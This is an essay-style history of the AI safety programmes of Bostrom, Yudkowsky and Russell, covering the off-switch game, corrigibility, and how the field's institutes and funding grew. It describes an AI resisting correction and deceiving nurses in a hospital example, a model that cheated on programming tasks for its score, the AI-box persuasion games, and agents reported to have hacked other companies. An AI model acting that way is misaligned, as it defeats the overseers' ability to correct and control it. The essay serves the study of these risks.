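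In most earlier games, the robot had to learn about ten or fewer preference parameters, often in a small grid with goals such as collecting lemons. *AssistanceZero* (2025) assists in a world like the video game *Minecraft*, with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. No computer could store a separate probability for each goal, so this is strong evidence that the approach can work without an explicit list. But the world is still simulated, its designers chose the range of possible goals, and there is no risk that the assistant will disable its off switch.

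Large language models still don't follow this framework. Their developers can train them to ask questions and accept correction, but reinforcement learning usually rewards a model for its score, and the model need not treat that score as evidence of anything else. The OpenAI model that cheated on its programming tasks had learned what users wanted but optimized for the score anyway, contrary to Russell's first principle.

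Russell also told Carroll that designers should prove that the software itself will keep to the principles, however capable its learned parts become. They would have to show that it can never rewrite its own objective and will never persuade a person to rewrite it. He expects the second guarantee to be much harder, because any AI that communicates with people can influence those who can change its code.

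## How the three programmes differed

Russell wanted to prove that a machine would benefit people, while Yudkowsky wanted to prove that it would keep its goal while rewriting itself. Bostrom was working on a problem that neither kind of proof would settle.

| | Bostrom | Yudkowsky | Russell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | What could permanently ruin humanity's future, and what should people do about it first? | How can people build a self-improving AI that stays beneficial? | How can a machine help people when nobody can write down what they want? |
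| Source of the machine's goals | A top goal that designers choose, perhaps by an indirect method such as CEV | What the makers meant (2001), later what humanity would want on reflection (2004) | People's preferences, which the machine infers from their behaviour |
| What counts as a solution | A lower probability of existential disaster | A design that keeps a good goal through every rewrite | A theorem that the machine benefits people, under stated assumptions |
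| How sudden the danger is | Superintelligence follows soon after human-level AI | Possibly weeks or hours | Simple systems already do harm, and superintelligence needs several more breakthroughs |
| Main early readers | Philosophers and transhumanists | Transhumanists, programmers and donors, mostly online | AI researchers and students |

Bostrom could be right about the size of the risk without knowing how to build an AI. Yudkowsky needed a working design for a safe AI, and needed someone to build it before anyone built a less safe one. Russell's theorems may be correct, but they describe a robot far simpler than the machines that companies sell.

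Yudkowsky and Russell also disagreed about how far a machine should look past what people do. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky imagined a planet where two parties, the Dexters and the Sinisters, fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both want fewer accidents, and each believes its own side is safer. He thought a perfectly Friendly traffic controller would send cars to whichever side really has fewer accidents. A machine built on Russell's principles would start from the Dexters' habit of keeping right. It would reach Yudkowsky's answer if it took the habit as a sign of what they believe about safety, but it would try to let them keep right if it took the habit as something they want for its own sake. Russell's principles leave that interpretation to the designer's model of human behaviour. Yudkowsky went further and wanted an ideal AI to do the Friendly thing even if every programmer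 was wrong about what that was.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky agreed in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* that nobody could make a general AI safe by checking its behaviour in every situation. They gave the example of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Its programmers could not predict its moves, because they did not play that well themselves, but they had good reason to expect the moves to lead towards a win. Engineers would likewise have to verify what a general AI is trying to do. Bostrom and Yudkowsky compared these engineers to someone who promises that a new aeroplane is very safe but has no idea whether it will flap its wings or fill itself with helium. The paper describes what a solution must achieve but does not provide one, whereas Russell and his colleagues provided proofs for a much smaller problem.

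Russell's case also depends least on a sudden intelligence explosion. He likes to answer people who say that superhuman AI will never come with the story of the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" on 11 September 1933, the day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. But in his 2017 interview Russell said that AI would not arrive as abruptly, because it needs more than one breakthrough. *AI: The Story So Far*, a set of his slides, adds that even machines less intelligent than people need the right values to work among them, and that companies have strong economic reasons to give machines those values. Russell's work therefore still applies to household robots if he is wrong about superintelligence, whereas much of Yudkowsky's caution was unnecessary if he was wrong about speed.

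Russell wrote largely for sceptical colleagues, and most of the middle section of those slides answers their objections one at a time. When people say it is too soon to worry, he asks when they would start worrying about an asteroid due to hit the earth in 2066. Others had compared worrying about AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell thought a better comparison was spending billions to move humanity to Mars with no plan for what to breathe.

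In their joint paper, Bostrom and Yudkowsky also considered whether a machine's own interests could matter, a question Russell's principles leave out. They thought a machine able to feel pain would be morally more like a living animal than a stuffed toy, and that it makes no moral difference whether a mind runs on silicon or neurons. Russell's first principle counts only human preferences, so the suffering of such a machine would matter only if people cared about it. The same is true of Yudkowsky's CEV, so his own design is in some tension with the joint paper on this point.

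### A hospital AI that reduces reported pain

Suppose a hospital tells an AI to reduce the pain that patients report, which averages 6 out of 10. Better treatment would bring both the real and the reported pain down to 4. But the AI makes complaining so tedious that most patients give up, because that brings the reported score even lower, to 1, though the real pain stays at 6.

Bostrom would place the fault in the final goal, which a more capable AI would only pursue more effectively. The AI would also have a reason to stop the staff from changing the goal, since a corrected AI would let the reported score rise again. He would have the designers make the patients' welfare the top goal. But by the categories in his 2002 paper, the hospital's mistake is local and, for most patients, endurable. Doctors can see people in pain and switch the system off. Bostrom's main concern would be to prevent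 anyone from giving such a goal to a machine that nobody could switch off.

Yudkowsky would say that the AI has mistaken an indicator of success for success itself. A rule against suppressing reports would not be enough, since the AI could sedate everyone until they had nothing to report. Under his 2001 design, the AI would treat "reduce reported pain" as the programmers' imperfect description of their goal, and would ask them before doing anything they might not have intended. CEV goes further. If a patient refuses morphine only because they wrongly believe that one dose causes addiction, the AI would consider what they would choose if they knew the truth.

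Russell sees the fault in the AI's certainty that the score is the objective. Suppose the AI is instead unsure what a patient wants. It estimates a 70% chance that a stronger drug would be worth +10 to her, and a 30% chance that it would be worth −20 because she would rather stay awake to see her family. Giving no drug is worth 0.

- Give the drug without hearing from her: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 1
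- Let her speak first, and give it only if she wants it: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

The AI would therefore lose 6 by suppressing her reports, so it has a reason to protect them without needing a rule that tells it to. The calculation assumes that she knows what she wants and says so. The AI would have trouble telling a stoical patient who never complains from one who feels no pain, unless its designers had told it about stoicism.

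A hospital manager might propose the simpler remedy of having nurses examine a random sample of patients and compare their findings with the reports. This is probably the best remedy for a present-day system, because it needs no theory of what patients want. But it would fail against an AI that could deceive the nurses or choose which patients they saw. Yudkowsky planned for that case from the start, so he gave little attention to safeguards of this kind.

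### External reference semantics and the off-switch game

In the hospital example, Yudkowsky's 2001 design and Russell's 2016 design both lead the AI to listen because it might be wrong about its goal. Yudkowsky's AI gains by asking its programmers, and the robot in the off-switch game gains by waiting for the human. Both gains come from the value of information, which is how much better an agent expects to do if it can learn something before it acts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call their reasoning exactly analogous to the theorem that free information never has a negative expected value for a rational agent. I. J. Good published a proof of that theorem in 1967. Anyone who applied standard decision theory to an uncertain goal could have reached the same conclusion.

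The two works differ in what the machine is uncertain about. Yudkowsky's AI tries to find out what "Friendliness" is, and it treats its programmers' words as evidence about something they may have misunderstood themselves. In the off-switch game, the robot is uncertain about a single number, the value of its plan to the human. If the human wants to rob a bank, a robot that knows this will help, since only the human's utility counts. Yudkowsky's AI could treat the same wish as a mistake. However, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues know exactly what their robot is uncertain about, because they assume that the human has a utility function, while Yudkowsky had no finished account of what Friendliness refers to.

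*The Off-Switch Game* is also easier to check than *Creating Friendly AI*, which describes an informal architecture with worked examples but no theorem. *Creating Friendly AI* covers an AI that rewrites itself, suffers accidental damage, or learns that its designers' philosophy was wrong, but nobody can say precisely when the architecture would work. The later paper gives stronger evidence for a narrower claim, about one decision by a robot that never changes its own code. Its assumptions are explicit, so a reader can change one and see what happens. For example, if the human errs too often, the robot stops waiting for the human's decision.

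### What the documents show about influence

Citations and joint publications establish some links between the programmes, though a similarity between two designs does not show that one came from the other. The closest links are between Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who both wrote to the Extropians' mailing list in the 1990s. In 2008 Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković edited *Global Catastrophic Risks*, an academic collection from Oxford University Press. Yudkowsky wrote two of its chapters, one on AI and one on the biases that distort people's judgement of very large risks. He and Bostrom then wrote their paper on the ethics of AI for a Cambridge handbook. Its passage on Deep Blue cites an earlier text by Yudkowsky as the source of the idea.

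The earliest clear link to Russell is the third edition of his textbook with Norvig, in 2009. It summarises Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter on AI, including his advice that designers should build in friendliness from the start and recognise that their designs may be flawed. The textbook also discusses checks and balances on AI systems that change over time. Russell thought of his own remedy for flawed designs, a machine that is unsure of its objective, on the Paris Metro some five years later. The textbook does not propose such a machine, and nothing in it shows that Yudkowsky's chapter led Russell to the idea.

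*The Off-Switch Game*, by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, cites *Corrigibility*, a 2015 workshop paper by Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Stuart Armstrong and Yudkowsky. The later paper calls its own model "similar in spirit" and adopts the word "corrigible" for agents that let people switch them off. Soares and his co-authors had tried to adjust an AI's utility function so that the AI would not resist being switched off. According to *The Off-Switch Game*, this can at best produce a robot that is indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

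Russell's group traces the difference to what the robot believes about the person at the switch. Suppose a plan is worth 8 on average, and the robot thinks the switch goes off at random half the time. Waiting is then worth 4, so the robot does better to act at once. It has a reason to wait only if it believes that a person is more likely to press the switch when the plan is bad. The group took up a problem that Yudkowsky and others had posed, and offered a different solution. Its reference list includes Omohundro's paper on AI drives but neither *Creating Friendly AI* nor anything by Bostrom, though its members may have read work they did not cite.

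Russell's accounts of his own thinking are similar. In the 2017 interview he names Turing, Good, Minsky and Wiener as the people who saw the danger early, and leaves out Bostrom and Yudkowsky. But he endorsed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and discusses its arguments in *Human Compatible*.

Russell's work also influenced people connected with MIRI, the institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, and by 2017 some of them were working on Russell's version of the problem. MIRI keeps Russell's slides on its website. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* grew out of a workshop in MIRIx, a programme of local research groups that MIRI supported. It showed that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics, whatever the robot believes about the plan and about human error.

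### Where the three stand in 2026

Yudkowsky has changed his mind about policy more than the other two. The contents page of *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) marked regulation and relinquishment with a minus sign and "selective support" with a plus. He now wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, he and Soares write that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die" (quoted in The Decoder, *If anyone builds it everyone dies researchers warn*). *The Problem* (Bensinger et al., 2025), a statement Yudkowsky co-wrote, says that a sufficiently aggressive policy response could still avert this.

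Yudkowsky and Soares propose banning advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. Bostrom notes that their treaty would have no end date, although they seem to favour building superintelligence after a very long delay. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in an anniversary post under the book's title, show no sign of softening their position. They describe how AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet and hacked other companies that summer, and write that "we need all hands on deck".

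Russell wants AI companies to prove that their systems are safe and benefit people before they go ahead. In 2017 he thought that putting the brakes on AI would be "extremely difficult" because the technology was worth so much money, though he pointed out that biologists had agreed in the 1970s not to modify the human genome. In March 2023 he and more than 30,000 others signed an open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments, according to Time's *Stuart Russell*. He proposed the proof requirement in a January 2026 interview, Handelsblatt's *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026) ("It is time to get rid of the CEO"), but conceded that "safe" is much harder to define for AI than for an aeroplane. This is a serious difficulty for his proposal, since a regulator cannot demand proof of safety without a definition of it.

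Russell blames governments more than company heads, who he says cannot slow the race alone. Market Realist quotes him as calling it "a total dereliction of duty" to let private companies play Russian roulette with every human being. In November he raised a more specific worry about open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026) reports his suggestion that manufacturers build an unremovable security lock into chips. He still recommends AI that is uncertain about its goals, and now adds that when it lacks information it should put humanity's interests above those of its user. The lock addresses a problem that uncertainty cannot, because a user who can retrain a model can also remove its uncertainty.

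Bostrom disagrees with both Yudkowsky and Russell by name. In his 2026 paper on timing, he responds to the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by saying that one could equally maintain that if nobody builds superintelligence, everyone dies, since ageing and disease will kill everyone now alive. He also rejects the comparison with Russian roulette, and cites Russell as one of the people who use it. Many of his models favour fast development followed by a brief pause, a strategy he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Häggström calls this accelerationism, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances, though the label fits the fast development better than the pause.

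A brief pause at the right moment also requires someone who can impose it. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, warns that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow development deliberately. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to create those tools. They do not ask anyone to slow down yet, so someone who agrees with Bostrom about speed could sign.

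Bostrom and Yudkowsky disagree partly about whose interests to count and partly about how likely extinction is. In Bostrom's simplest model, launching is the better choice whenever the risk of extinction is below 97%. Yudkowsky thinks the risk is higher than that, so by his estimate even someone who cares only about people now alive should refuse to launch. When Bostrom adds the option of waiting for safety research, never launching is best if the risk starts extremely high and research barely reduces it. Yudkowsky believes the world is close to that case, at least with current methods.

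## How the research communities were formed

Hardly anyone had a paid job in AI safety when Yudkowsky and two supporters founded the Singularity Institute in 2000. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), a charity evaluator's review of the field, put the annual budgets of his institute and Bostrom's at about $1 million each. In 2016 Russell opened a third centre with a grant of $1.1 million a year.

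Yudkowsky found collaborators by writing essays and waiting for readers to get in touch, Bostrom by hiring researchers into a university institute, and Russell by training doctoral students.

### From a mailing list to the Singularity Institute

Yudkowsky's first audience was on mailing lists. *History of AI Risk Thought* (pedrochaves et al.) says that he and Ben Goertzel, who wanted to build general AI, both emerged from discussions on the Extropians' list. Yudkowsky then ran his own list, SL4, short for "shock level four", the top of a scale he had devised for how strange a future someone can consider calmly. It was for people who already took superintelligence seriously and wanted to discuss what to do about it.

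In these years Yudkowsky also tested Vinge's claim that a smart enough AI could talk its way out of confinement. He played an AI that could communicate only by text, and a volunteer played the gatekeeper. In two games in 2002 and a third in 2005, the gatekeeper let the AI out. Yudkowsky never published the conversations, so outsiders can't judge what persuaded the volunteers. The third gatekeeper, Carl Shulman, went on to work for the Singularity Institute and later wrote papers with Bostrom on AI races and digital minds.

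*Timeline of AI safety* dates the institute's founding to 27 July 2000. The founders were Yudkowsky, Sabine Stoeckel and Brian Atkins, who supplied much of the early money. On its tax forms, the institute said its purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". It changed this wording in 2007.

The staff's work changed more gradually than the wording. Burden and colleagues could not determine exactly when the institute stopped trying to bring about advanced AI and started focusing on its dangers. Yudkowsky had lost faith in his original plan by the end of 2002, but he still hoped to build a safe AI before anyone built an unsafe one. For several years, the same design work could serve either purpose.

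From 2006 to 2012 the institute also ran a yearly conference, the Singularity Summit, which began at Stanford. It attracted inventors, investors and AI researchers, many of them more hopeful about fast technological progress than Yudkowsky. The institute then sold the "Singularity" brand to Singularity University, a Californian education company, and renamed itself MIRI in 2013. By then it was finding most of its researchers outside the conference.

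### Overcoming Bias and LessWrong

Overcoming Bias began as a group blog in November 2006, and Yudkowsky became one of its main writers. *Timeline of AI safety* says that Hanson started it, while *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) lists it among the projects of Bostrom's institute, where Sandberg worked and Hanson was a research associate. The blog therefore connected Yudkowsky's readers with Bostrom's institute from the start.

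Most of Yudkowsky's essays there were about how people reason badly. He thought many people rejected his arguments about AI because of general mistakes in reasoning, so he set out to correct those first. In February 2009 he used the essays to start LessWrong, a forum where readers could publish posts and vote on other people's.

The Singularity Institute's report on its work in 2009, quoted in *Timeline of AI safety*, calls LessWrong "a key venue for SIAI recruitment". Many participants in its Visiting Fellows programme had first heard of the institute through the forum. Reading Yudkowsky's essays was an informal selection process, because anyone still reading after several hundred of them probably liked abstract argument and already shared many of his assumptions.

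Recruiting researchers through LessWrong cost little and did not depend on credentials. Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory on the forum, had no academic post in philosophy. Nate Soares was a software engineer at Google when he discovered LessWrong. He joined MIRI in 2014 and was running it a year later. The disadvantage was that recruits had learned the subject mainly from Yudkowsky, and most academics never saw their work.

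MIRI's director, Luke Muehlhauser, announced in April 2013 that the institute would put less effort into public outreach and more into the mathematics of Friendly AI. In November 2014 MIRI opened a forum for technical work, separate from LessWrong. By then others were doing much of the outreach. Anna Salamon, who had worked at the Singularity Institute, led the Center for Applied Rationality, which taught LessWrong's ideas about reasoning at workshops. In December 2016 she wrote on LessWrong that the centre would now focus on AI safety.

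### Bostrom's institute at Oxford

In 1998 Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association to make transhumanism more academically respectable than it had been among the Extropians. The association started a journal, later called the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, which published Bostrom's paper on existential risks in 2002. As a membership society, the association couldn't offer researchers a salary and an office.

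He got both in 2005 from James Martin, a writer and consultant on computing who had become a major donor to Oxford. Martin's new school at the university set up the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) for an initial three years, and gave it £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012. At first Bostrom had only three salaried researchers. According to Sandberg, they felt they had to write papers that other academics would recognise, and sometimes took on less relevant topics for the funding. Their first major project, funded by the European Union, was about the ethics of enhancing human abilities.

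Academic appointment panels limited whom Bostrom could hire at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a restriction LessWrong did not have. But the institute's affiliation with Oxford made it easier to bring established scholars to a meeting on human extinction. Yudkowsky spoke at FHI's 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks, along with specialists in other dangers.

AI became FHI's main subject partly by accident. Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009, and the chapter on AI grew until it became *Superintelligence*. In January 2011 FHI held its first conference devoted to AI, where Bostrom circulated an early manuscript. The speakers included Demis Hassabis, who had just co-founded the AI company DeepMind. FHI then hired two technical safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012. After another conference in December 2012, FHI staff and Yudkowsky's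 colleagues discussed plans over breakfast.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* became a bestseller in 2014. In *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015), Miles Brundage, then at Arizona State University, called it by far the best work on its subject, though he found its argument for a sudden intelligence explosion inconclusive and its policy proposals vague. He noted that Bill Gates and Elon Musk had recommended it. Brundage later worked at FHI and then at OpenAI.

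### How FHI chose and trained people

FHI's staff grew to about 40 just before the pandemic. Sandberg describes crowded offices, standing-room-only research meetings, and whiteboards covered in half-finished arguments. He often didn't reach his desk in the morning because someone drew him into a conversation on the way.

The institute hired people on contracts of two or three years because it was very hard to dismiss university employees. About 30% received an extension. Sandberg thinks the short contracts let Bostrom take chances on unusual candidates, and favoured people who loved the work over those who wanted a career. The contracts presumably also put off good researchers who needed a secure job.

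Many applicants were too specialised for an institute that combined philosophy, computer science and biology. In 2018 FHI therefore started a Research Scholars Programme, led by Owen Cotton-Barratt, which gave young researchers two years to work on a broad range of questions. The same year, FHI began funding Oxford doctoral students in subjects from law to zoology.

Some members of FHI went on to found or lead other institutions. Its administrator, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, became the first executive director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which opened at Cambridge in 2012. Allan Dafoe joined FHI in 2017 to start a programme on how governments and companies should manage AI. It became FHI's largest team, and in 2021 it left Oxford to become the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. Jason Matheny, another former member of FHI, founded the Center for Security and Emerging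 Technology in Washington in 2019.

Sandberg warns that his history "will not be unbiased, nor complete", and he acknowledges that many of FHI's outside associates did most of the work of building these fields. But the careers are documented, and they suggest that FHI's greatest practical effect may have been to give people a few years to become experts on a subject that had no university department.

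### The Puerto Rico conference

Researchers from all three lines of work met in Puerto Rico from 2 to 5 January 2015, at a conference organised by the Future of Life Institute, which Max Tegmark, Jaan Tallinn and others had founded the year before to reduce risks from powerful technologies. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Russell attended, as did Vinge, Hanson and Hibbard. Musk, the founders of DeepMind, and Ilya Sutskever, who would co-found OpenAI that December, were also there.

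Russell was in contact with Bostrom's institute, FHI, before his public warnings of 2014. In September 2013, two months before his talk at the London art museum, he gave the main address at an FHI conference in Oxford on the philosophy and theory of AI. This contact does not show that anyone at FHI persuaded him.

An open letter published that month called for research on making AI "robust and beneficial". Its signatories included Russell, Norvig, Hawking and Musk. Soares later described the conference as the turning point at which top academics began to focus on the risks of AI. The letter is weaker evidence of that shift than its list of signatories suggests, because its research agenda ranged from unemployment to software security. GiveWell was unsure how many signatories thought they were supporting research on losing control of advanced AI.

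Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million to distribute, and it announced its first grants on 1 July. Researchers at FHI received $1.8 million, most of it for a new centre on AI strategy under Bostrom. Russell received about $340,000. Safety research had until then depended on a few patrons, but now a computer scientist with no connection to transhumanism could apply for a grant for it.

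### Effective altruism and a much larger funder

*Effective altruism* is a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Two Oxford philosophers, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, played a large part in founding it. Ord, who worked at FHI, showed in an early paper that some health programmes in poor countries do far more good than others for the same money, so a donor who chooses badly can lose 99% of the possible benefit. Bostrom's calculations about future lives led effective altruists to consider the risk of human extinction as well as diseases such as malaria.

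People around Yudkowsky also joined the effective altruism movement early. In July 2013, Muehlhauser, who was then running MIRI, published a post naming four focus areas for effective altruists: poverty, animal suffering, the long-term future, and building the movement itself. He put AI safety under the long-term future. In August 2015, Bostrom, Russell, Soares, Dewey and Musk sat on a panel about AI at the movement's main conference.

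The effective altruism movement gave AI safety a new way to recruit. A student who had never read Yudkowsky could come to the field by asking which career would help the most people. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice service that grew out of the movement in Oxford, published a profile of AI risk in April 2016 and a guide to careers in AI policy the next year.

The Puerto Rico conference also brought in a major funder. Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025) began as a project of GiveWell and distributes the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its staff had discussed AI risk for several years. They paused their investigation when they heard about the conference, attended it, and in August 2015 added $1.2 million to Musk's money. In May 2016 the director, Holden Karnofsky, announced that AI risk would be a major priority.

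GiveWell had looked for good arguments against preparing for the danger and was largely unconvinced by those it found. It had consulted senior computer scientists, but several of its own experts came from the communities it was assessing. Muehlhauser had come from MIRI, Dewey came from FHI in 2015, and its scientific advisers included Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. They knew the subject well but were also more likely than most experts to think it important.

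Open Philanthropy's larger grants show how quickly the scale changed. The figures come mainly from *Timeline of AI safety* and Sandberg. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* records the last grant.

| Date | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | MIRI | $500,000 |
| August 2016 | Center for Human-Compatible AI (Russell) | $5.6 million over five years |
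| March 2017 | FHI | $2 million |
| March 2017 | OpenAI | $30 million |
| October 2017 | MIRI | $3.75 million over three years |
| 2018 | FHI | £13.3 million |
| 2019 | Center for Security and Emerging Technology | $55 million over five years |
| 2021 | Center for Human-Compatible AI | $12 million over five years |

FHI's 2018 grant was about three times what it had raised in its first eleven years. The foundation gave MIRI smaller grants because it had doubts about MIRI's research. It increased its support in 2017 after a machine learning researcher it respected reviewed one of MIRI's papers very positively. By then it had also made enough other grants that one to MIRI would look less like a special endorsement.

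### Thiel, Tallinn and other donors

Before Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety, the field relied heavily on two rich donors from the technology industry. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, supported the Singularity Institute and its summits, but appears to have stopped giving to AI safety after 2015. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype, became interested in the field after reading Yudkowsky's essays. He supported MIRI and co-founded both the Cambridge centre and the Future of Life Institute.

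Tallinn also linked Yudkowsky's community with Russell's. In December 2017 he gave about $5 million to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which helps academic researchers with tasks that universities are slow to arrange. Its founder, Andrew Critch, had helped start the Center for Applied Rationality and also worked at Russell's centre. Open Philanthropy gave the initiative about $400,000, partly so it could provide contract workers for Russell.

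Some of the money depended on the volatile cryptocurrency market. MIRI raised an exceptional amount in 2017, when cryptocurrency prices soared and several holders donated, and it could not match that amount afterwards. Tallinn's giving rose to between $15 million and $20 million in 2021, mostly because of the price of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. The next year Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, set up a Future Fund that supported AI safety. The exchange collapsed that November, leaving the fund's grantees unsure whether their projects would survive.

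### Russell's centre at Berkeley

Russell had the standing in computer science that MIRI and FHI lacked. Open Philanthropy (2016) knew of no mainstream academic of comparable seniority who was as focused on the risks it cared about. It recommended a grant of $5,555,550 to launch his Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). It hoped that a well-funded centre at a major university would make safety a recognised part of machine learning.

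The grant was not large compared with what Russell thought he could use. He estimated that he could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in the first year and eventually about $7 million a year. He had other funding from the Future of Life Institute, an American defence research agency and a British charity, the Leverhulme Trust, but had already committed most of it. Open Philanthropy estimated a 50% chance that within two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation in the field.

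CHAI recruited as academic centres usually do, through professors who could supervise students. Russell's partners included Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan at Berkeley and other professors at Cornell and Michigan. A doctoral student who wanted to work on robots or reinforcement learning could choose a safety problem for a thesis without first joining a movement. The *CHAI Progress Report* (Russell, 2022) records nine faculty investigators and about 25 doctoral students.

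The centre's members sent most of their papers to leading conferences on AI, machine learning and robotics because they did not want their ideas to stay within what the report calls "a relatively small and cloistered AI safety community". FHI's researchers had begun publishing at AI conferences for a similar reason, after AI practitioners doubted that the subject contained any real science.

This method is slow. Six students finished their doctorates in the eighteen months to the end of 2021, and four more in the year to spring 2023, so CHAI was producing about four PhD graduates a year. But these graduates could teach others. CHAI (2020) announced that Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who had led the work on the off-switch game, would become a professor at MIT, and that Jaime Fernández Fisac had taken a similar post at Princeton. *Progress Report* (Russell, 2023) lists the four later graduates, including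 Andrea Bajcsy, who became a professor at Carnegie Mellon, and Adam Gleave, who went to FAR.ai, a new organisation for AI safety research.

Two of the students also started projects for the wider community. Rohin Shah's *Alignment Newsletter* summarised new research, and Daniel Filan hosted a podcast in which he questioned researchers about their papers. In 2021 Russell gave the BBC's Reith Lectures, which reached tens of millions of people. He already had a laboratory when he addressed the public on this scale, whereas Yudkowsky had built an audience first and found researchers in it.

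### Links to DeepMind

Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010. Legg had known Yudkowsky's circle for years. He had argued with Yudkowsky about Friendly AI on Overcoming Bias in 2008, and had won the $10,000 Canadian Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence Prize. He and Hassabis spoke at the 2010 Singularity Summit and used the trip to meet Thiel, who became their first major investor. Tallinn also invested.

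When Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, it agreed to set up an AI ethics board. *Timeline of AI safety* says that Legg, Hassabis, Thiel and Tallinn "are believed to have been influential in the process", though this leaves open how much each of them did.

The research links are easier to check. In 2016 Armstrong, at FHI, and Laurent Orseau, at DeepMind, published a paper on how to interrupt a learning agent without teaching it to avoid interruption. The next year DeepMind released a set of small test worlds, including one that checks whether an agent will disable its own off switch. Standard learning programs did badly, which did not surprise DeepMind's researchers because the programs were not designed for such problems.

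DeepMind also hired from all three communities. Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, joined its safety team, as did Shah from CHAI. Dafoe moved to DeepMind from the governance centre he had started at FHI. Dragan, one of CHAI's founding professors, later became the company's head of AI safety and alignment.

### Links to OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's founders came to AI safety partly through Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Musk recommended it on Twitter in August 2014. In February 2015, Sam Altman, then president of the investment firm Y Combinator, wrote that superhuman AI was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" and praised the book in the same post. He and Musk announced OpenAI that December.

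Altman also credited Yudkowsky, in a February 2023 tweet, with getting many people interested in general AI, helping DeepMind find funding, and being critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing, since Yudkowsky by then regarded both companies as a danger to everyone. The claim about funding fits the story of Thiel and the summit, but the main evidence for the claim about OpenAI is Altman's own word.

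Several of OpenAI's early safety researchers had already worked with one of the three communities. Paul Christiano attended MIRI's workshops on self-modifying agents and helped start AI Impacts, a forecasting project funded through MIRI. In June 2016 he, Amodei and four others published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which dealt with practical failures in learning systems, such as a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase or gets its reward without cleaning. The paper made AI safety accessible to engineers who did not care about superintelligence. At OpenAI, Christiano and Amodei helped develop the method of training models on human comparisons of their outputs.

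Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017 also gave Karnofsky a seat on the laboratory's board. The foundation was by then funding both researchers who studied how dangerous advanced AI might be and a laboratory that intended to build it. It funded OpenAI partly to gain influence over how the laboratory handled safety.

In 2018 FHI and OpenAI worked together on a report about malicious uses of AI. Brundage, then at FHI, was its first author, and his co-authors included Amodei and his OpenAI colleague Jack Clark. Brundage joined OpenAI that year. Jan Leike, who had worked on technical safety with Armstrong at FHI, went to DeepMind and then led OpenAI's work on alignment.

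Amodei, his sister Daniela, Clark and several other OpenAI employees left to found Anthropic in 2021. Tallinn led its first large round of investment, and Bankman-Fried's companies led the second, in 2022. So two funders of AI safety research also invested in a company that builds powerful AI. Leike moved to Anthropic in 2024, and Karnofsky the year after. Christiano left OpenAI at about the same time as the Amodeis but founded a non-profit, the Alignment Research Center. Its model-testing team became METR, which has since assessed how fast Anthropic's research is accelerating.

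People, money and ideas reached the companies through these careers and investments, but this does not show that the companies depended on them to exist. Hassabis and Legg already wanted to build general AI before they met Thiel, and Google was investing heavily in neural networks by 2012. The evidence is stronger for a narrower claim, that the companies had safety teams early because some of their founders and investors had already accepted the argument that such teams were needed.

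### Three changes in 2024

All three communities changed within five months. In January 2024 MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of research, reversing its 2013 choice. It had spent two decades looking for a few unusually able researchers, and now it needed to persuade voters and officials. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, for that audience.

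FHI closed on 16 April 2024. In 2020, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which housed it, had stopped it from raising money or hiring. As a result, much of the £13.3 million grant remained unspent. The lead researchers and most of the junior ones gradually left, and in late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts. Sandberg blames the closure on "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". By one administrator's count, it took 308 emails to get one small grant, already approved, into FHI's account.

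Sandberg also admits that he and his colleagues neglected university politics and several times misjudged how the rest of Oxford would take their messages. In its closing statement, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) attributes its end to "administrative headwinds". Both accounts come from FHI's side, and the faculty may have seen it differently. Being part of Oxford had made FHI respectable, but it also meant the university could close it, a risk MIRI never faced.

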